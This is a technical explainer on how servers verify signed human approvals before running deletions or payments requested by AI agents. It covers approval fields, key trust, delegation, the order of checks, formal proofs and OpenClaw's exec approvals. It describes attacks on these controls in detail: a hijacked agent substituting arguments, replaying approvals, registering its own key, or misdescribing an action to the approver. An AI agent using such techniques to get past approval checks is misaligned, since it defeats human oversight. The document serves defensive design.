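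During a long deletion, node-7 should compare each file with its entry in the approved list immediately before deleting it, and stop if one does not match. If node-7 checked the files only at the start of a ten-minute job to delete 400 of them, someone could replace the last file while node-7 was deleting the first.

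## What must an approval contain, and who may sign it?

Node-7 can now check whether a payload matches the one in an approval. It still has to verify who signed the approval, whether that person was entitled to sign it, and which server and limits it covers. An approval artifact is a record that lets a node verify all of this itself. Companies keep other records that people call approvals, but they are of little use to a node that doesn't trust its dispatcher.

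### Records that look like approvals

When an operator clicks "approve" in a workflow tool, the tool usually sets a field in its database. Schrock points out that whoever runs the approval system also controls that database. Another common record of approval is a bearer token, a credential that works for anyone who holds it. The table covers the case where node-7 already has the public key of any service that signs its records.

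| Record | What node-7 can verify without the dispatcher | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Database field set to "approved" | At most, that the field has this value now | Who set it, and for which payload |
| Session login | That the operator logged in, if the login service signs its sessions | What the operator agreed to afterwards |
| Bearer token | Which permissions the issuer granted, if the issuer signs its tokens | Whether the holder stole it, and whether anyone approved this deletion |
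| Log entry | That the logging service made the entry, if it signs its entries | Whether the approval in the entry took place |
| Approval artifact | That an approver's key signed this exact deletion, for node-7, within stated limits | Whether the approver understood it |

### An approval for the backup deletion

Schrock's individual draft on authorization receipts, revised twice in August 2026, lists the fields of an approval in unusual detail. Suppose the operator is called Maria. In a slightly simplified version of the draft's format, with hashes and random values shortened, her approval could look like this:

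```
{
  "context_type": "ep.signoff.v1",
  "action_hash": "sha256:e58b...",
  "policy_id": "backup-deletion@v4",
  "policy_hash": "sha256:1d90...",
  "initiator": "disk-agent",
  "approver": "maria",
  "approver_index": 1,
  "required_approvals": 1,
  "audience": "https://node-7.example.com",
  "authorization_instance": "Zk41...",
  "nonce": "p7Xw...",
  "issued_at": "2026-10-07T09:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-08T09:00:00Z"
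}
```

Maria's device puts this text into canonical form, hashes it and signs the hash, so changing any field invalidates the signature. The action hash is the payload digest, and the context type is the purpose label.

The policy identifier names the company's rules for such deletions, and the policy hash covers their exact content. Suppose somebody edits version 4 to require two operators but forgets to change the version number. The identifier in Maria's approval still matches the policy, but the hash doesn't, so node-7 rejects the approval.

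Node-7 uses the approver's name to look up the public key. It also compares that name with the initiator's to check that the initiator isn't approving its own request. If the signature did not cover the initiator's name, a compromised dispatcher could change it to bypass this check.

The draft also lets the initiator give a reason for asking, chosen from six categories such as irreversibility or uncertainty, with up to 280 characters of explanation. Maria's signature shows that the reason was part of what she signed, but not that it is true. Schrock forbids policy systems from relaxing any requirement because of the stated reason, since a hijacked agent could otherwise learn what to write to get requirements relaxed.

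Node-7 compares the approval's audience field with an identifier in its own configuration, not with another value in the message, because the dispatcher could make those two values match. The field is easy to forget; the summary of Schrock's previous revision mentioned an audience, but the sample approval lacked one until August.

The issue and expiry times limit how long a forgotten approval remains dangerous. Schrock's sample approval for a bank payment lasts 15 minutes. Maria's lasts 24 hours because the deletion may wait in a queue overnight, but the longer window also leaves more time for circumstances to change.

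Maria can tell from the number of approvals required whether hers is the only signature needed, and from the index which approver she is. Node-7 has to take the actual requirement from a policy it trusts. Otherwise, a compromised dispatcher could ask Maria to sign an approval that requires only one signature when the company's rules require two.

The nonce is a random value that belongs only to Maria's signature. The authorization instance, also random, identifies the whole attempt to get this deletion approved. Node-7 records the instance as used when it acts on the approval.

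### Evidence and permission

Schrock's draft states that a receipt is "evidence, not authorization". A valid signature shows that Maria's key was used to approve this deletion at some point. Whether node-7 may delete the files now also depends on the company's current policy, Maria's current authority and whether node-7 has already used the approval.

Suppose that an hour after Maria signs, a court orders the company to keep its backups. Her approval is still genuine, but it no longer justifies the deletion. If the company has updated its policy, node-7 should refuse. The draft's verifier therefore reports a good approval as "satisfied", not "allowed". Another component, the authorization server, considers this result when deciding whether to grant permission. The server must also tie each approval to a single grant, so that presenting the same approval twice does not produce two grants.

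A company without an authorization server can have node-7 decide from a local policy whether to allow the deletion. Distinguishing this decision from the signature check still matters because it keeps developers from treating a valid signature as the last check. Neither the approval nor Schrock's separate record of its use proves that the files were deleted.

### Signatures or shared keys?

A MAC is quicker to compute than a signature, and some systems use one for approvals. But any server that can verify a MAC can also forge one, so if Maria and all 200 servers shared a key, an attacker who broke into one server could forge her approvals for all of them.

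Suppose each server has a 1 per cent chance of a break-in during a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one server leaks the shared key is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

With signatures, the servers hold no secret that could leak in this way.

The company could instead give each server its own MAC key for each approver. An intruder on node-7 could then forge approvals only for node-7, which they already control. But with three approvers and 200 servers, the company would have to create, deliver and protect 600 secret keys. With signatures, it needs only three private keys, and the public keys don't have to be secret.

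A MAC can't show an outsider who made it, so Schrock bars MACs from any step that an outsider needs to verify. Schrock allows them elsewhere, for example to authenticate an operator's own scheduled jobs. By the same reasoning, the dispatcher can use MACs on its delivery messages to node-7 if Maria signs the approval they contain.

### Who may sign

Schrock's draft does not allow the initiator of an action to approve it, and each approval must come from a different person. This is separation of duties, the principle that stops employees from signing off their own expenses.

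When an AI agent initiates a task, the request can satisfy the rule that the initiator and approver must differ even though only one person has made a decision. If Maria tells the agent to free some disk space and then approves its request, Node-7 receives the agent's name as initiator and Maria's as approver. For important deletions, the company could record the person who instructed the agent and require somebody else to approve.

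For riskier actions, a policy can require *m* of *n* approvers to sign. The values of *m* and *n* affect how hard it is to forge an approval and how easy it is to get a genuine one. The table is based on the assumptions that an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of stealing each approver's key, that each approver is reachable 90 per cent of the time, and that all these events are independent.

| Approvals required | Chance that an attacker gets enough keys | Chance that enough approvers are reachable |
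|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 90% |
| 1 of 3 | 2.97% | 99.9% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 81% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 72.9% |

Requiring signatures from any two of three approvers makes an approval harder to forge than relying on a single approver, and approval is still possible when one approver is unavailable. Adding approvers without raising the threshold makes forgery easier, because the attacker has more keys to choose from. The advantage over a single approver is smaller if one phishing email or one flaw in a phone could expose several keys.

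Node-7 must also check that the signer is allowed to approve this kind of task. Suppose an intruder steals a key from an employee who may approve software updates but not deletions. A deletion signed with that key would carry a valid signature from a real approver. In Schrock's procedure, the verifier therefore compares the approvers in the request with a list chosen independently under the current policy. If the dispatcher could choose the list, it could pick the approvers who were easiest to deceive.

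Requiring several approvers does not stop them from conspiring, and it does not help if somebody threatens one of them. One person with two identities in the system can also pass as two approvers. Schrock acknowledges these limits and claims only that signatures make such abuse easier to trace.

### Combining approvals from separate attempts

Suppose the deletion needs approval from both Maria and a second operator, Tom. The dispatcher asks them at nine o'clock. Maria signs, but Tom refuses because the latest backup has failed. At ten, after the backup has succeeded, the dispatcher presents the same request again. Tom signs, but Maria refuses because she has just heard about a possible court order.

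The two operators never agreed, but the dispatcher holds one valid signature from each. Both cover the same payload, policy and server, and neither has expired. If node-7 only counted signatures, it would delete the files.

The authorization instance prevents this. The nine o'clock and ten o'clock requests have different random identifiers, and every approver in an attempt signs the same identifier. Node-7 rejects the combination because Maria's identifier differs from Tom's.

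The dispatcher must not choose the identifier, because a compromised dispatcher could use the same value both times. Schrock requires the system that relies on the approval, or a component it trusts, to generate and register the identifier. Node-7 could create the value when an operator opens the request, as in the challenge described earlier.

An operator's device can also sign a refusal, which ends the attempt under Schrock's rules. Node-7 can enforce this only if it receives the refusal, which a compromised dispatcher could withhold. Even then, node-7 won't run the deletion if too few operators have approved it.

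### How node-7 learns which keys to trust

Node-7 has to get Maria's public key in a way that prevents a compromised dispatcher from tampering with it. Software distributors have the same problem, since the servers that deliver their updates may be under attack.

The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates on which work began in 2009, solves it by dividing authority among four roles:

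- The root role names the keys that clients should trust for all the other roles.
- The targets role lists the files that clients may install, and can delegate part of that job.
- The snapshot role records which versions of those lists belong together.
- The timestamp role regularly signs a short statement that identifies the latest snapshot.

Each role has its own keys and a threshold, the number of keys that must sign. Two signatures from the same key must count only once towards the threshold. The root keys should stay offline. The timestamp key has to be online because an automated process uses it, but it can't authorise a file. According to the specification, a system must not use online keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install.

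Uptane, a standard for updating the software in vehicles, uses the same four roles so that one stolen key doesn't necessarily expose the whole system. Foundries.io, whose customers manage fleets of connected devices, lets a fleet's administrator keep the targets key offline. According to the company's guide *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, replacing that key involves creating a new root file, signing it with the root key and re-signing the existing software with the new targets key.

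The backup company could use this structure for approvers. Five senior employees each hold an offline root key, and three of them must sign any change to the list of approvers. Every ten minutes, an online service signs a statement containing the hash of the current list. The dispatcher can carry the list and the statement to node-7 but can't alter either. An intruder who steals the online key can present an old list as current until that list expires, but can't add a name to it.

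This arrangement still needs an initial set of trusted keys. TUF requires client software to ship with trusted root keys, but its specification leaves securing that first installation to other means. For node-7, an administrator could put the five root public keys on the disk image before the server first contacts the dispatcher. If the dispatcher also installs the operating system, it controls which root keys the node trusts, so none of the later signatures help.

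Any three of the company's five root keys are enough to sign a new root file. If an attacker steals one or two, the holders of the remaining keys can sign a root file that replaces the stolen ones. If the attacker steals three, the company should assume that malware is already on the affected machines, according to the specification, and safe recovery is nearly impossible. The company would have to reinstall its 200 servers. Loss is a more common problem than theft, according to Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*. The company can lose two keys and still sign root files with the other three.

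### Enrolling an approver

In Schrock's format, an approver's entry in the list contains a name, a public key, the dates between which the key is valid, the person's roles and a class that describes who holds the private key. The strongest class is for keys created inside a phone or security key that never releases them. These keys use WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, and require a fingerprint or PIN for each approval. The verifier checks that the device confirmed the user this way and signed the hash of this particular approval.

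To enrol Maria, an administrator might meet her in person, watch her create the key on her device, and check that the public key in the new entry matches the one shown on the device. Three root key holders then sign the updated list. This check needs care because node-7 can only verify that the key listed under "maria" signed the approval. Schrock leaves the organisation to link that name to the actual person.

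### Withdrawing a key or an approval

If Maria loses her phone, the company removes her key from the list, but node-7 will keep accepting the key until it receives the change. Node-7 could check the list online before every deletion, but then no deletion could run during an outage. A stored copy of the list lets node-7 work offline, but the older the copy is allowed to get, the longer a stolen key can be used.

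Suppose the online service signs its statement every ten minutes and node-7 accepts each statement for an hour. When the network is working, a withdrawal takes effect within about ten minutes of the new list's release. An intruder who blocks updates can extend that to an hour. The one-hour limit also lets node-7 keep running deletions for at least 50 minutes after losing contact. If node-7 accepted statements for a week, it could work through a much longer outage, but an intruder could also delay a withdrawal for up to a week.

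A thief can also backdate an approval, since the issue time is just a value the signer writes. Schrock acknowledges in the later August revision that a signature and the signer's own timestamp are not enough to distinguish an old approval from one forged after the theft. Node-7 should therefore check Maria's key against the current list, not the list in force at the stated issue time. This also cancels her genuine approvals still in the queue, so another operator has to approve those deletions.

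An auditor who looks at the case a year later instead needs to know whether Maria's approval was valid when node-7 accepted it. The current list doesn't show that. Schrock requires independent evidence of the order of events, such as a signed log checkpoint from before the theft. If there is none, the verifier must report the result as indeterminate.

Maria may also want to cancel a single approval without revoking her key. She can sign a cancellation that names the authorization instance, and node-7 then marks that instance as used. The cancellation needs a route to node-7 that does not depend on the dispatcher, because the dispatcher could withhold it. Without such a route, the expiry time is the only reliable limit on the approval, which is a good reason to keep the validity period short.

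### Passing on part of an authority

Maria may want to let someone else, or an agent, use part of her authority without approving each action. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are credentials whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them. They work through a chain of MACs. Node-7 starts one by computing a tag from a secret key *k* and an identifier:

*t*₀ = MAC(*k*, identifier)

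Suppose this macaroon permits any backup work on node-7, and Maria holds it. To give the agent a narrower version, she adds the restriction *c*₁, "only /srv/backup/tmp", and uses the old tag as the key for a new one:

*t*₁ = MAC(*t*₀, *c*₁)

She gives the agent the identifier, *c*₁ and *t*₁, but not *t*₀. The agent can add another restriction, such as "before Friday", by computing *t*₂ from *t*₁. It can't remove *c*₁, because that would require *t*₀, and the MAC can't be inverted to recover *t*₀ from *t*₁. Node-7 knows *k*, so it can recompute the whole chain and check that the command meets every restriction.

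Because macaroons rely on a MAC, each server needs its own key *k*, or one compromised server could create macaroons that the others would accept. Macaroons are also reusable, so an attacker who hijacks the agent can make any number of deletions in /srv/backup/tmp until Friday, unless Maria limits the number and node-7 keeps count.

Schrock's draft has a similar rule for approvers who act on someone else's behalf. A deputy's authority covers only what both the delegation and the original approver's authority allow. The draft recommends no more than two links in a delegation chain, and each link needs its own signature. Schrock's reference implementation does not yet check the delegation rule.

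### Using a secret without handing it over

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, object that macaroons and similar tokens leave the agent holding something it can reuse. Their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) lets a user authorise one use of a secret without giving the secret to the agent. Suppose the company keeps a second set of backups in cloud storage, and deleting them requires an access key. A separate program, the custodian, stores the access key in encrypted form. A deletion then takes four steps:

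1. The agent proposes an operation *o* to the custodian.
2. The custodian generates a random value *r*, which it will accept once, and sends *o* and *r* to Maria's device.
3. Maria reviews the operation. Her device signs a hash of *r* and *o* and, in the same step, derives the key that unlocks the stored secret. It sends both to the custodian over an encrypted channel.
4. The custodian verifies the signature, unlocks the access key, deletes the files and returns only the result to the agent.

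The operation has three parts:

*o* = (act, bind, valid)

The first part, *act*, contains the type of operation, the secret to use and the permitted scope. For Maria's deletion, these are "use", the cloud access key and the list of old backups. The second, *bind*, names the program that may redeem the approval and, if the secret itself will leave the custodian, who may receive it. The third, *valid*, contains an expiry time and a use count, which is either a positive whole number or unlimited. A count of 1 suits Maria's deletion.

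SUDP depends less than Schrock's receipts do on a program checking the approval. The custodian normally can't decrypt the access key until Maria's device supplies the unlocking key, so skipping the signature check would not be enough to use the access key. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder in the custodian's memory can read the access key while it is decrypted, and they suggest running the custodian inside protected hardware.

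In a test by Yu and colleagues, a call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. The test used a simulated security device and left out the time a person takes to decide. Yu and colleagues wrote their security proofs by hand and leave machine-checked proofs to future work. The proofs depend on several assumptions, including that the operation contains every detail that affects what the secret can do.

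### Standing grants

A standing grant is an approval that covers repeated future actions within fixed limits. In SUDP, it can be used any number of times until it expires, and Yu and colleagues recommend it for low-risk routines such as reading an inbox. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement in which, before the agent starts work, the user signs the permitted scope, a time window and a hash of the operator's instructions.

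With a standing grant, Maria signs a rule instead of the digest of one payload. For example, she might allow the agent to delete files older than seven days from /var/tmp on node-7, up to 50 times, until the end of the month. For each command, node-7 checks that the payload falls within the rule and adds one to its count. As with nonces, it has to check and update the count in a single step.

If a grant for 50 deletions covers all 200 servers and each server keeps its own count, the agent can make 10,000 deletions. The company therefore needs either a separate grant for each server or a shared counter.

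Standing grants also prolong some risks that are brief with single approvals. Under SUDP, the custodian has to keep the unlocking key for as long as the grant lasts, so a month-long grant gives an intruder a month to find it. A standing grant also continues to apply after circumstances change. A grant to delete backups older than 30 days would, like a replay, still allow node-7 to delete the last good copy after the backup job had failed. A safer rule would also require node-7 to confirm before each deletion that, say, seven newer backups exist and are readable.

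## In what order should a node run the checks, and what do they guarantee together?

Node-7 can now check who signed an approval, whether the payload matches it, and whether the node has already acted on that approval. Most of these checks only read data, so their order makes little difference. But node-7 can't undo marking an approval as used or deleting files, so any check that could make it refuse the command has to come first.

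### The algorithm

Before the first command arrives, node-7 needs its own identifier, a clock, the company's current policy, a list of approvers that the root key holders have signed, and a durable store of used approvals. It then handles each command in eight steps:

1. Parse the message strictly. Refuse it if a field appears twice, contains invalid characters or is missing from the tool's schema.
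2. Verify the approver's signature with a public key from the node's own list, which the node has checked against its trust root. Never use a key that arrives with the message.
3. Compare the audience with the node's own identifier, and the issue and expiry times with the node's own clock.
4. Build the payload from the command and from local facts, such as the node's name and the hash of the installed program. Compute its digest and compare it with the digest the approver signed.
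5. Apply the current local policy. Check that this approver may approve this kind of action, that there are enough approvals, and that nothing now forbids it.
6. Consume the approval by inserting its identifier into the store of used approvals, in one atomic step that fails if the identifier is already there.
7. Run exactly the payload from step 4, using the node's private copy.
8. Sign a record of the outcome.

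If one of the first six steps fails or the node can't complete it, the node refuses the command. When an action needs several approvals, the node repeats steps 2 and 3 for each one and checks that all the approvals belong to the same attempt.

*OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft on approvals signed by a person's device, adds a rule to step 3. The verifier must also set its own limit on how long an approval may last, because the device chooses the expiry time and is the least trusted component in the draft.

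### Why this order

The first five steps change nothing on node-7, and a command has to pass all of them, so their order can vary. For example, the node could check the expiry time before the signature and save a few milliseconds on old commands. Parsing has to come first, however, because the other checks need its result, and verifying the signature early means that the more complicated policy code handles only data that an approver has signed. Thallapelly fixes the order only where one check depends on another, and recommends running every applicable check and reporting all the failures, which helps developers find mistakes. The node should not send details of the failures to untrusted senders if they would reveal which keys it accepts.

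A node has to finish the checks before it marks an approval as used. If node-7 marked the approval on arrival, an attacker who copied a command in transit could change one character and send the damaged copy ahead of the original. The copy's signature would fail, but node-7 would already have marked the approval as used and would refuse the genuine command as a replay. Thallapelly puts this step last for that reason, so that a failed message leaves no trace in the store. Applying the policy before marking the approval also protects Maria's approval during an outage. If node-7 can't reach the policy system, it refuses the command but can accept the same approval later.

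The node must also consume the approval before it executes the task. Deleting 400 files may take ten minutes, and a second copy of the task that arrived during that time would pass every check if node-7 had not yet marked the approval as used. The drawback is that a crash between steps 6 and 7 loses the task, as explained earlier.

Node-7 may also look in the store at the start to reject obvious repeats, but only the insertion in step 6 determines whether the approval is unused. Thallapelly's procedure looks up the nonce in its eighth step and records it in its thirteenth, without requiring the two to be indivisible, so the race between two copies described earlier can still occur. Similarly, the approval can expire while node-7 waits for a slow policy check, so the node should compare the expiry time with its clock again when it consumes the approval.

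### The backup deletion from start to finish

Maria signs her approval at nine in the morning on 7 October, and it is valid for 24 hours. The command waits in the queue and reaches node-7 at three the next morning.

Node-7 parses the message and finds each expected field exactly once. It looks up "maria" in its list of approvers and verifies the signature with her public key. The audience is node-7's own identifier, and the approval has six hours left. Node-7 then builds the payload. It takes the path and the 30 days from the command, and supplies its own name and the hashes of the deletion program and the list of backups to keep. The payload's digest matches the one in Maria's approval.

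The policy allows Maria to approve deletions alone, its hash matches the one she signed, and no court order is in force. Node-7 inserts the authorization instance into its store, and the database accepts it. The node then starts the deletion program with an empty environment and the values it has just checked, and the program deletes 12 old backups. Node-7 signs a record containing the payload digest, the authorization instance, the start and finish times and the names of the deleted files.

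The next table shows how node-7 and node-8 handle the four failures described at the start. Replay has two rows because node-7 can delete an identifier from its store once the approval has expired. After that, only the expiry check stops a replayed copy.

| Failure | Check that stops it | What happens without that check |
|---|---|---|
| The dispatcher changes 30 days to 3 | Digest comparison (step 4) | Maria's signature is still valid, and node-7 deletes nearly a month of recent backups |
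| A copy arrives an hour after the first run | Consumption (step 6) | The approval has not expired and everything matches, so node-7 runs the deletion again |
| A copy arrives a month later | Validity period (step 3) | Node-7 may have removed the old identifier from its store, and then it runs the deletion again |
| The command goes to node-8 | Audience (step 3) | Node-8 runs the command unless the payload also names the server |
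| Nobody approved the deletion | Signature (step 2) | An intruder writes an approval with the right digest, audience and dates, and node-7 accepts it |

The audience check overlaps with the digest comparison in this example because the payload also names node-7. If the payload were a general command that named no server, such as one to clear a temporary directory, node-8 would compute the same digest, and only the audience check would stop it from running the command.

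The remaining steps prevent other failures. Without the schema in step 1, node-7 would accept an argument that Maria had signed without knowing what it did. Without the policy check, it would carry out a deletion that a court had forbidden, or one approved by someone allowed to approve only software updates. If node-7 fetched the command from the queue again instead of running its private copy, it might run a command it hadn't checked.

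A company can test this by taking a command that node-7 accepts and changing one thing at a time. Thallapelly publishes a valid approval and six variants that a verifier must refuse, including one for a different amount, one that has expired and one that the verifier has already accepted. None of the six has an invalid signature, so developers would have to add that test. If the node still refuses a command after developers switch off the check being tested, another check overlaps with it.

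If node-7's keys, policy, clock, store and verifying program are all sound, the checks guarantee that it runs a payload only if that exact payload was signed for node-7 with an authorized approver's key. They also guarantee that each approval leads to at most one run.

### A formal proof for ASU

Kodathala and colleagues have proved a similar guarantee for ASU, their approval gateway. The agent sends a tool call to the gateway, which puts it into canonical form and stores it. If the policy requires approval, the agent receives only an identifier for the pending request. The gateway sends a description of the stored call directly to the user's phone, where a passkey signs the call's digest. When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway changes the approval's status from "approved" to "consumed" in one atomic step and executes the stored call.

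They modelled this protocol in Tamarin, the tool that Cremers and colleagues used on the power-grid protocol. The attacker in the model controls the agent, reads everything the gateway returns, sees every signature and can send the gateway any message. The two properties that matter most for node-7 are these:

- Effect binding means that if an action runs under an approval, the user approved that action under the same identifier beforehand.
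- Single use means that each approval identifier leads to at most one execution.

The analysis consists of 53 lemmas, precise statements that Tamarin either proves or refutes with an attack. All 53 results matched what Kodathala and colleagues expected, but some lemmas described deliberately weakened designs, where they expected Tamarin to find an attack. The proofs cover any number of sessions.

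Effect binding depends on three hypotheses. The researchers dropped each one in turn, and Tamarin found an attack every time.

| Hypothesis | Attack when it is dropped |
|---|---|
| The user decides from the gateway's description, not the agent's explanation | The agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice", and the user approves it |
| Only the owner of the device can register a user's first key | The agent registers its own key first and approves its own calls |
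| The page that requests the signature shows the action being signed | The page shows one action and gets a signature for another |

Single use holds without any of these assumptions. In the first and third attacks, the user's key signed the action that ran, but the user had agreed to something else. Node-7 would accept the signature in either case. In the second attack, the user's key was never involved, so the company has to control how approvers enter node-7's list.

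Kodathala and colleagues also removed the checks themselves. Removing the consumption step broke only the single-use guarantee. When the approval did not cover the exact action, effect binding failed but single use still held. This agrees with the table of failures for node-7, in which the digest comparison and the consumption step stop different attacks. In separate work on authorization receipts, Schrock reports that ten properties hold in a Tamarin model that joins approval, authority, revocation and execution, and that leaving out consumption allows someone to replay a receipt.

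The ASU model omits expiry times because a fresh identifier for each approval already prevents reuse in the model. The proof therefore does not cover step 3's validity period. It also applies only to the protocol, not to the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of Python, where a programming error could still break either property.

### From a gateway to separate nodes

In ASU, a central gateway runs the checks and executes the call. Kodathala and colleagues assume the attacker can't reach the gateway's host, credentials or store. If node-7 ran the whole procedure, it would take the gateway's place, and the reasoning behind both properties would apply to it. But ASU keeps a single record of consumed approvals. With separate nodes, ensuring that each approval is used only once also requires that the approval name its node or that the nodes share a store.

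ASU's token mode is closer to a system with separate nodes. The gateway issues a short-lived signed token that covers the payload digest, the audience, an expiry time and a single-use identifier. A separate system verifies the token, records the identifier and executes the call. For a deletion, node-7 would itself check the signature, audience, expiry and digest, and whether the identifier had already been used. None of the main lemmas concerns these tokens.

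However, the token does not contain Maria's signature, so an intruder who controls the gateway could issue tokens for deletions she never approved, just as a dispatcher that holds the signing key can sign anything. Node-7 could prevent this by also requiring the signature from Maria's phone. ASU keeps that signature as a receipt, and verifying it offline takes 0.144 milliseconds and needs no secret. The signed call would have to name node-7, and node-7 would have to check that the token and the receipt contain the same digest.

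### The substitution and replay trials

Kodathala and colleagues also attacked a working version of ASU and several weaker designs. In the substitution trials, the agent replaced the approved arguments before execution. In the replay trials, it presented a used approval again to try to make a payment of 80 US dollars twice. When the approval covered a whole run or session, both attacks succeeded in all 20 trials. Neither attack succeeded against ASU.

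Substitution also succeeded every time against one-time codes. Each code works only once, but it is not tied to a specific action, so single use alone did not protect the arguments.

In these scripted trials, one program played the compromised agent and used one fixed technique in each scenario, another played the approver, and the payments went to a simulated ledger. As in their link-swap trials, the result follows from the designs. The trials show that the gateway's code behaves as designed against these techniques, but not how it would fare against an attacker who adapts.

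The weaker design in the trials also seems to differ from the one in the proof. In Tamarin, an approval that did not cover the exact action could still be used only once. In the trials, replay always succeeded against such approvals, probably because the tested version let one approval cover everything in a session. The replay result therefore reflects two missing protections, binding to the exact action and single use, and doesn't show how much each contributed, while the proof separates them more clearly.

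### What a record of execution can prove

Node-7's record in step 8 lets an auditor check later what happened. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, proposes a format in which each record states what an agent attempted, the policy decision and the outcome. A hash links each record to the one before it, so removing or changing a record in the middle breaks the chain. An auditor can't tell from the chain alone whether someone has cut off the newest records, so node-7 should regularly send the latest hash to another machine.

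Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, claim a broader guarantee about records. In their design, a gateway signs each decision to allow or deny an action, a component called the effector makes the change, and a recorder signs the history. A validator then tests the record against five conditions. A record that passes should mean that:

- every change had a valid permission
- every change stayed within the permitted scope
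- denied actions changed nothing
- nobody altered the history
- an auditor can reconstruct the run from its recorded inputs

Their soundness theorem limits the chance that an attacker produces a record that passes although one of these five statements is false:

*P* ≤ *c* + *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + *ε*₃

Here *c* is the negligible chance of forging a signature or finding two inputs with the same hash. The other terms are the chances of failures in how a company runs the system, where *ε*₁ is the chance that a change goes unrecorded, *ε*₂ that the run depended on an input nobody declared, and *ε*₃ that the recorder's clock runs backwards. The theorem also assumes that there is a single gateway and that attackers don't have the gateway's or the recorder's keys.

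Rhodes and Kang give no values for the three *ε* terms, and they acknowledge that the proof mostly adds up the ways the system can fail. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the company's own controls. To prevent unrecorded changes, they let only the effector hold the credentials for making changes, and they require it to get a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before each one. On node-7, only the verifying process would have the right to delete files in /srv/backup, and it would record its intention before each deletion and the outcome afterwards.

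Node-7 still needs its own checks despite the theorem. Every change in the record must point to a permission, but none of the five conditions prevents two changes from pointing to the same one. A record could therefore pass even if a deletion ran twice. The scope test also compares only general capabilities, such as deleting backups, so it might not detect that 30 became 3.

In tests, the validator rejected all 10,000 records from each of two kinds of simulated attack, one that bypassed the gateway and one that altered the history. Rhodes and Kang say this result follows from the design and confirms only that the mechanism works.

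### What the checks cost

In ASU, a call that needs approval takes a median of 3.5 milliseconds to return, based on 300 runs on a laptop. Verifying the passkey's signature takes 3.4 milliseconds. Kodathala and colleagues measured both inside a single process, so the figures exclude network delays and the time a person takes to read the request and decide.

Proof of Execution adds about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, including 1.1 for the gateway's decision and 0.8 for sealing the record. A single simple action took 66 per cent longer, rising from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, but a batch of 50 parallel actions took only 4 per cent longer. The prototype ran on one machine, so these timings exclude communication between separate servers. They also exclude the time needed to capture the long texts that an AI agent may read. Rhodes and Kang expect those texts to make the stored records ten to a hundred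 times larger.

The two figures measure different work, and neither system performs all eight of node-7's steps. Hashing the program could take longer than all the other steps together. At 500 MB a second, hashing a 50 MB program takes 100 milliseconds, which is insignificant for a deletion that waited 18 hours in a queue. But at 200 commands a second, even 3 milliseconds of checking per command would occupy one processor core 60 per cent of the time, so a busy node would need to spread the checks over several cores and avoid hashing the same program for every command.

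## How do current agent systems check approvals at the point of execution?

OpenClaw, the agent gateway mentioned earlier, is structured much like the company's dispatch system. Its gateway acts as the dispatcher and its node hosts as the executing nodes. If node-7 were an OpenClaw node with approvals switched on, it would run the deletion with the arguments the operator saw. But it could not verify for itself that the operator had agreed, because OpenClaw's nodes rely on the gateway to check approval.

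### How OpenClaw handles an approved command

According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the machine that runs a command also enforces the approval rules, which are stored in a local database. The `security` setting can allow no commands, only those on an allowlist, or all commands. The `ask` setting can require a person to approve no commands, only those not on the allowlist, or all commands. If a command needs approval but the prompt reaches nobody or times out, the machine refuses the command by default.

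Suppose the company has set node-7 to ask every time. Maria's approval of the deletion then involves five steps:

1. OpenClaw prepares a plan that contains the exact command, its working directory, and the agent and session that requested it.
2. The gateway stores the plan with the approval request and notifies the operators' apps.
3. Maria reads the command in her app and chooses "Allow Once".
4. The gateway sends the stored plan to node-7. It discards any changes the agent has since made to the command, directory or session, and a change to the environment variables makes the run fail.
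5. Node-7 applies its own rules, checks again that the program is the one it expects, and launches it.

Like ASU, OpenClaw runs a stored copy of the command and ignores whatever the agent sends later. The approval covers the working directory, the exact list of arguments, any environment variables in the request and, where applicable, the path of the executable.

Node-7 checks programs again just before launch because they could change after the first check. While applying its rules, it records which program each part of the command refers to. It then compares each program's real path at launch, after following any links, with the one it recorded. If other processes could overwrite the program, it also compares a hash of the contents. It refuses to run the command if the path or hash has changed. Programs in protected locations get only the path check, so an administrator can update them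 without invalidating the approvals that mention them, but those approvals do not fix the programs' contents.

OpenClaw acknowledges one gap in this check. While the node waits for a remote person to approve a command that will run inside a shell, it does not track the programs that the shell will call. If Maria takes an hour to answer, somebody could replace one of those programs in that time, and node-7 would record the replacement as the expected program.

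Scripts need a separate check because the executable is only the interpreter, and the script file determines what happens. OpenClaw tries to identify the one local file that the interpreter will run. If that file changes after the approval, the node refuses the command. If OpenClaw can't identify exactly one file, it does not create an approval, so it refuses some legitimate commands. The check also depends on recognising the interpreter, and OSV's *CVE-2026-32978* (2026) records that versions before 2026.3.11 did not tie approvals to the script file for some script runners. OpenClaw still calls the protection "best-effort", since a script can load other files that the approval does not cover.

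### What the defaults allow

By default, gateway and node hosts allow every command without prompting for approval, so none of these approval steps happens. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this as intentional for a single trusted operator, not a vulnerability by itself. Commands that target a sandbox are off until the owner allows them.

An owner who wants approvals on node-7 has to configure them on the node itself. The gateway also has a policy for nodes, but OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* calls it "coarse". That policy can switch off remote execution altogether, but it can't distinguish deleting backups from listing them. The node's rules may be stricter or looser than the gateway's.

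If the company set node-7 to ask only about commands that are not on its allowlist, Maria could also choose "Always allow here", which lets the same command run again without a prompt. If node-7 is set to ask every time, the prompt still appears. This standing approval is valid only for the exact arguments and the directory in which she gave it. Standing approvals that OpenClaw saved before version 2026.8.1 did not name the directory, and they stop working after an upgrade.

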